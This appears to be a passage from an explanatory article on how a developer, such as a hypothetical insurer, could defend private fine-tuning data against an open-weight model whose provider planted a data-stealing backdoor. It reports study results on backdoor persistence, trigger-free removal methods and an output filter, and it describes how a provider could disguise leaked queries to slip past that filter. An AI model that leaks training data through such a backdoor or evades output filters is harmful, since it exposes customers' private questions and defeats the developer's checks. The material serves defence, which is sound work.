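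Their attack tests whether the data included a record the attacker already has. Recovering an unknown question takes much more information, so a large ε might still protect the insurer from Zhang and colleagues' attack. But that backdoor wasn't designed to get past differential privacy. With an untrusted model, the insurer should choose ε by what the guarantee rules out, because an existing attack's low score doesn't show how much a better attack could reveal.

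### More training increases the leak

Training for longer might not protect the insurer's data, even though fine-tuning on clean data can make a model forget a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dolly for up to ten passes over the data, the leak generally grew with each pass and levelled off after seven or eight. The best-of-ten match ratio was above 80% in the later passes.

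Each extra training pass over the developer's data makes the model remember the private queries better but barely weakens the backdoor, because the secret instruction is so unlike anything in that data.

Shorter fine-tuning might protect the data better, because the leak was smallest after the first pass. The insurer could test the model after each pass and stop once its answers are good enough. Stopping early would reduce how much any model memorises, with or without a backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how good the answers were after each pass, so it's unclear how much this would protect the data without making the chatbot worse.

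### Taking personal details out first

No backdoor can make the model repeat a name or claim number that was never in the fine-tuning data. Before training, the insurer could replace names and claim numbers with placeholders, so that "I'm Ana Ruiz, claim 48213, does mould count?" becomes "I'm [name], claim [number], does mould count?" The model can still learn to answer the question.

Such cleaning often misses sensitive data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* cites several examples from regulators. In 2024, South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity numbers and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. Canadian regulators reported in 2026 that conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contained sensitive information despite filtering and human review.

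Removing names also doesn't protect the questions' commercial value, since a competitor can use "does mould count?" without knowing who asked it.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

Two studies from June 2026 offer ways to remove a backdoor without first finding its trigger. Both rely on similarities between backdoors, so removing one whose trigger the developer knows can also disable one whose trigger is unknown. The theoretical methods described earlier instead need the correct function to have a simple structure.

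In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues had the developer plant its own backdoor in the suspect model. They worked mainly with backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. The developer chooses a trigger, trains the model to obey harmful requests that contain it, and then trains the model to refuse those same requests.

They expected this to affect the attacker's backdoor because the two triggers change the model's internal activations in similar ways. For each trigger, they measured how adding it to ordinary prompts changed the activations, then averaged the changes. They compared triggers using the cosine similarity of these averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and usually 0.6–0.8 for different types.

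The table shows how often the attacker's trigger still made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model obey, in tests with 99 harmful requests:

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Training on refusals only | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Writing style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

With this method, the Llama model's scores for general helpfulness rose slightly, while those of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. After quantisation to 4 bits per weight, which Zhang and colleagues didn't try, Llama's random-string backdoor still worked 82.8% of the time.

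Some of the improvement may come from making the models more cautious in general. One backdoored Qwen model obeyed 23.2% of harmful requests even without a trigger, and the method cut this to 1.0%. General caution can't explain all of the improvement, because training on refusals alone worked much less well. More caution would still be welcome against data theft, since a customer chatbot has no reason to repeat its training data for anyone.

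In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models. Two made the model switch language, two changed the tone, two changed the text to uppercase or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger had no effect, and checked whether the others still worked.

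In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also disabled the one that switched to French, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed the letters. The same amount of training on ordinary text left all the backdoors working. The effect was strongest between backdoors whose removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways.

The two backdoors with fixed sentences kept working almost every time unless the training targeted them directly. This might favour the insurer, because the data-stealing backdoor has no fixed sentence. But none of the eight backdoors made a model repeat its training data, and neither study tested a backdoor that steals fine-tuning data.

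Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor method requires the developer to know what the attacker's backdoor does, and it worked much less well when the two backdoors had different purposes. The insurer can't know about every possible backdoor, but it knows it wants to prevent one that steals fine-tuning data. Before using any private data, it could train the model to repeat queries from a public dataset in response to a made-up instruction, then train it to refuse. If it did this after the private fine-tuning, the first step could teach the model to reveal customers' questions.

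The insurer would then have no direct way to tell whether the removal had worked. Researchers can check because they know the attacker's trigger. At best, the insurer could practise removal on models in which it had planted several backdoors itself, and hope that the provider's backdoor was similar.

Iwahana and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to adapt to their defense, since the developer adds the dummy backdoor only after receiving the model. But the provider can run the published method on its own copies with various dummy triggers and release a model whose backdoor survives. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, though they acknowledge that an attacker could try to build a backdoor with different internal effects. Bouger and colleagues make the same point about their own method. All eight of their triggers consisted of three uncommon words, so their models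 may have partly learned to ignore any strange group of three words.

In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different stages against each other and found that defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A provider stealing fine-tuning data plants the backdoor before fine-tuning and collects the data afterwards, so a removal method that works on a newly downloaded model also has to be tested after fine-tuning.

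### Blocking answers that repeat private queries

The insurer can also check each answer before the website sends it. Zhang and colleagues mention filtering training data from outputs only as a subject for future research, but a simple version is easy to describe:

1. The insurer splits each private query into every possible run of, say, six consecutive tokens and stores these runs in a table.
2. When the model writes an answer, the server looks up every run of six tokens from the answer in that table.
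3. If it finds a match, the server withholds the answer and generates another.

With 5,000 queries of 20 tokens each, the table would contain at most 75,000 runs, which a server can search almost instantly. The server would have to hold back a few tokens while the model writes, so that it doesn't send the start of a stolen query before recognising it.

A filter that blocked only complete queries would miss a lot. In the experiment with 15,000 outputs, the backdoored Qwen model reproduced 39.6% of the Dolly queries completely, but the average share of each query that it reproduced from the start was 58.1%. This means that it also revealed, on average, about the first 31% of each remaining query:

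(58.1 − 39.6) / (100 − 39.6) ≈ 0.31

Searching for shorter runs catches many of these partial copies, but copies with small changes can still get past the filter. Suppose a customer asked, "Does my policy cover mould in the bathroom?" and the model returns "Does my policy cover damp in the bathroom?" The longest shared run is four tokens, so a six-token filter lets the answer through. A four-token filter would catch it, but would also block every legitimate answer containing "Does my policy cover". Very short queries, such as "Does mould count?", have the same problem.

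The provider could exploit this by training the backdoor to change the text before returning it, for example by translating it or putting a symbol between the words. The provider could easily reverse the change, but the filter would find no matching runs. The model would have to learn this extra step and might make more mistakes, so the filter could still reduce the theft. The insurer could search for similar meanings instead of identical words, but many of its chatbot's normal answers about mould and burst pipes would resemble some customer's question.

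A filter can itself reveal private information. Wen and colleagues cite research showing that data filters and other components around a model can help an attacker find out what was in its training data. For example, if a visitor asked the chatbot to repeat a particular sentence and the server refused, the visitor would learn that the sentence was probably in the private data. The insurer can reduce this risk by having the filter ignore any words the visitor has just typed, which also prevents false alarms when the chatbot repeats a customer's question.

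Even an imperfect filter could expose the trigger. If the model's reply to a strange message contains an entire private query, the insurer should examine that message. Once the insurer has the secret instruction, it can block that instruction and use removal methods that require a known trigger. The provider could avoid this only by disguising every stolen query well enough that the filter matched none of them.

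### Checking where the model came from

Government security agencies regard downloaded models as a possible source of attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) says that attackers who exploit an AI supply chain could expose training data, make a system work less well or run malicious code. Agencies from seven other countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, co-issued the guidance, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*. In a version updated in March 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate also warns that pretrained models can already be compromised when an organisation adopts them.

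Checksums and digital signatures help a developer check that it has the right file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing even one weight changes the code. The insurer can calculate the checksum of its download and compare it with the one on the provider's own website. A signature also shows that whoever holds the provider's signing key approved the file.

These checks stop an attacker who alters a well-known company's model and uploads the copy under a similar name. They help much less with a model that someone has changed openly, such as one of the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. Its checksum is supposed to differ from the original's, so a correct checksum only confirms that the insurer received what that person uploaded.

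Neither check stops a dishonest provider. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the provider plants the backdoor before calculating the checksum and signing the file, so both checks pass. File formats that can't run code don't help either, because the backdoor is in the weights, as Wen and colleagues point out. A signature could still deter some providers. If someone later found the backdoor, the signed file would be strong evidence that it came from the provider or from someone with access to its key.

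An original model is safer for the insurer than a stranger's altered copy because fewer people have had a chance to tamper with it. Choosing a provider that it could sue, or one with a valuable reputation, also gives the insurer some protection, but only if someone eventually discovers the theft.

Code shipped with a model can also leak fine-tuning data, even when training is offline, so developers should review that code before running it.
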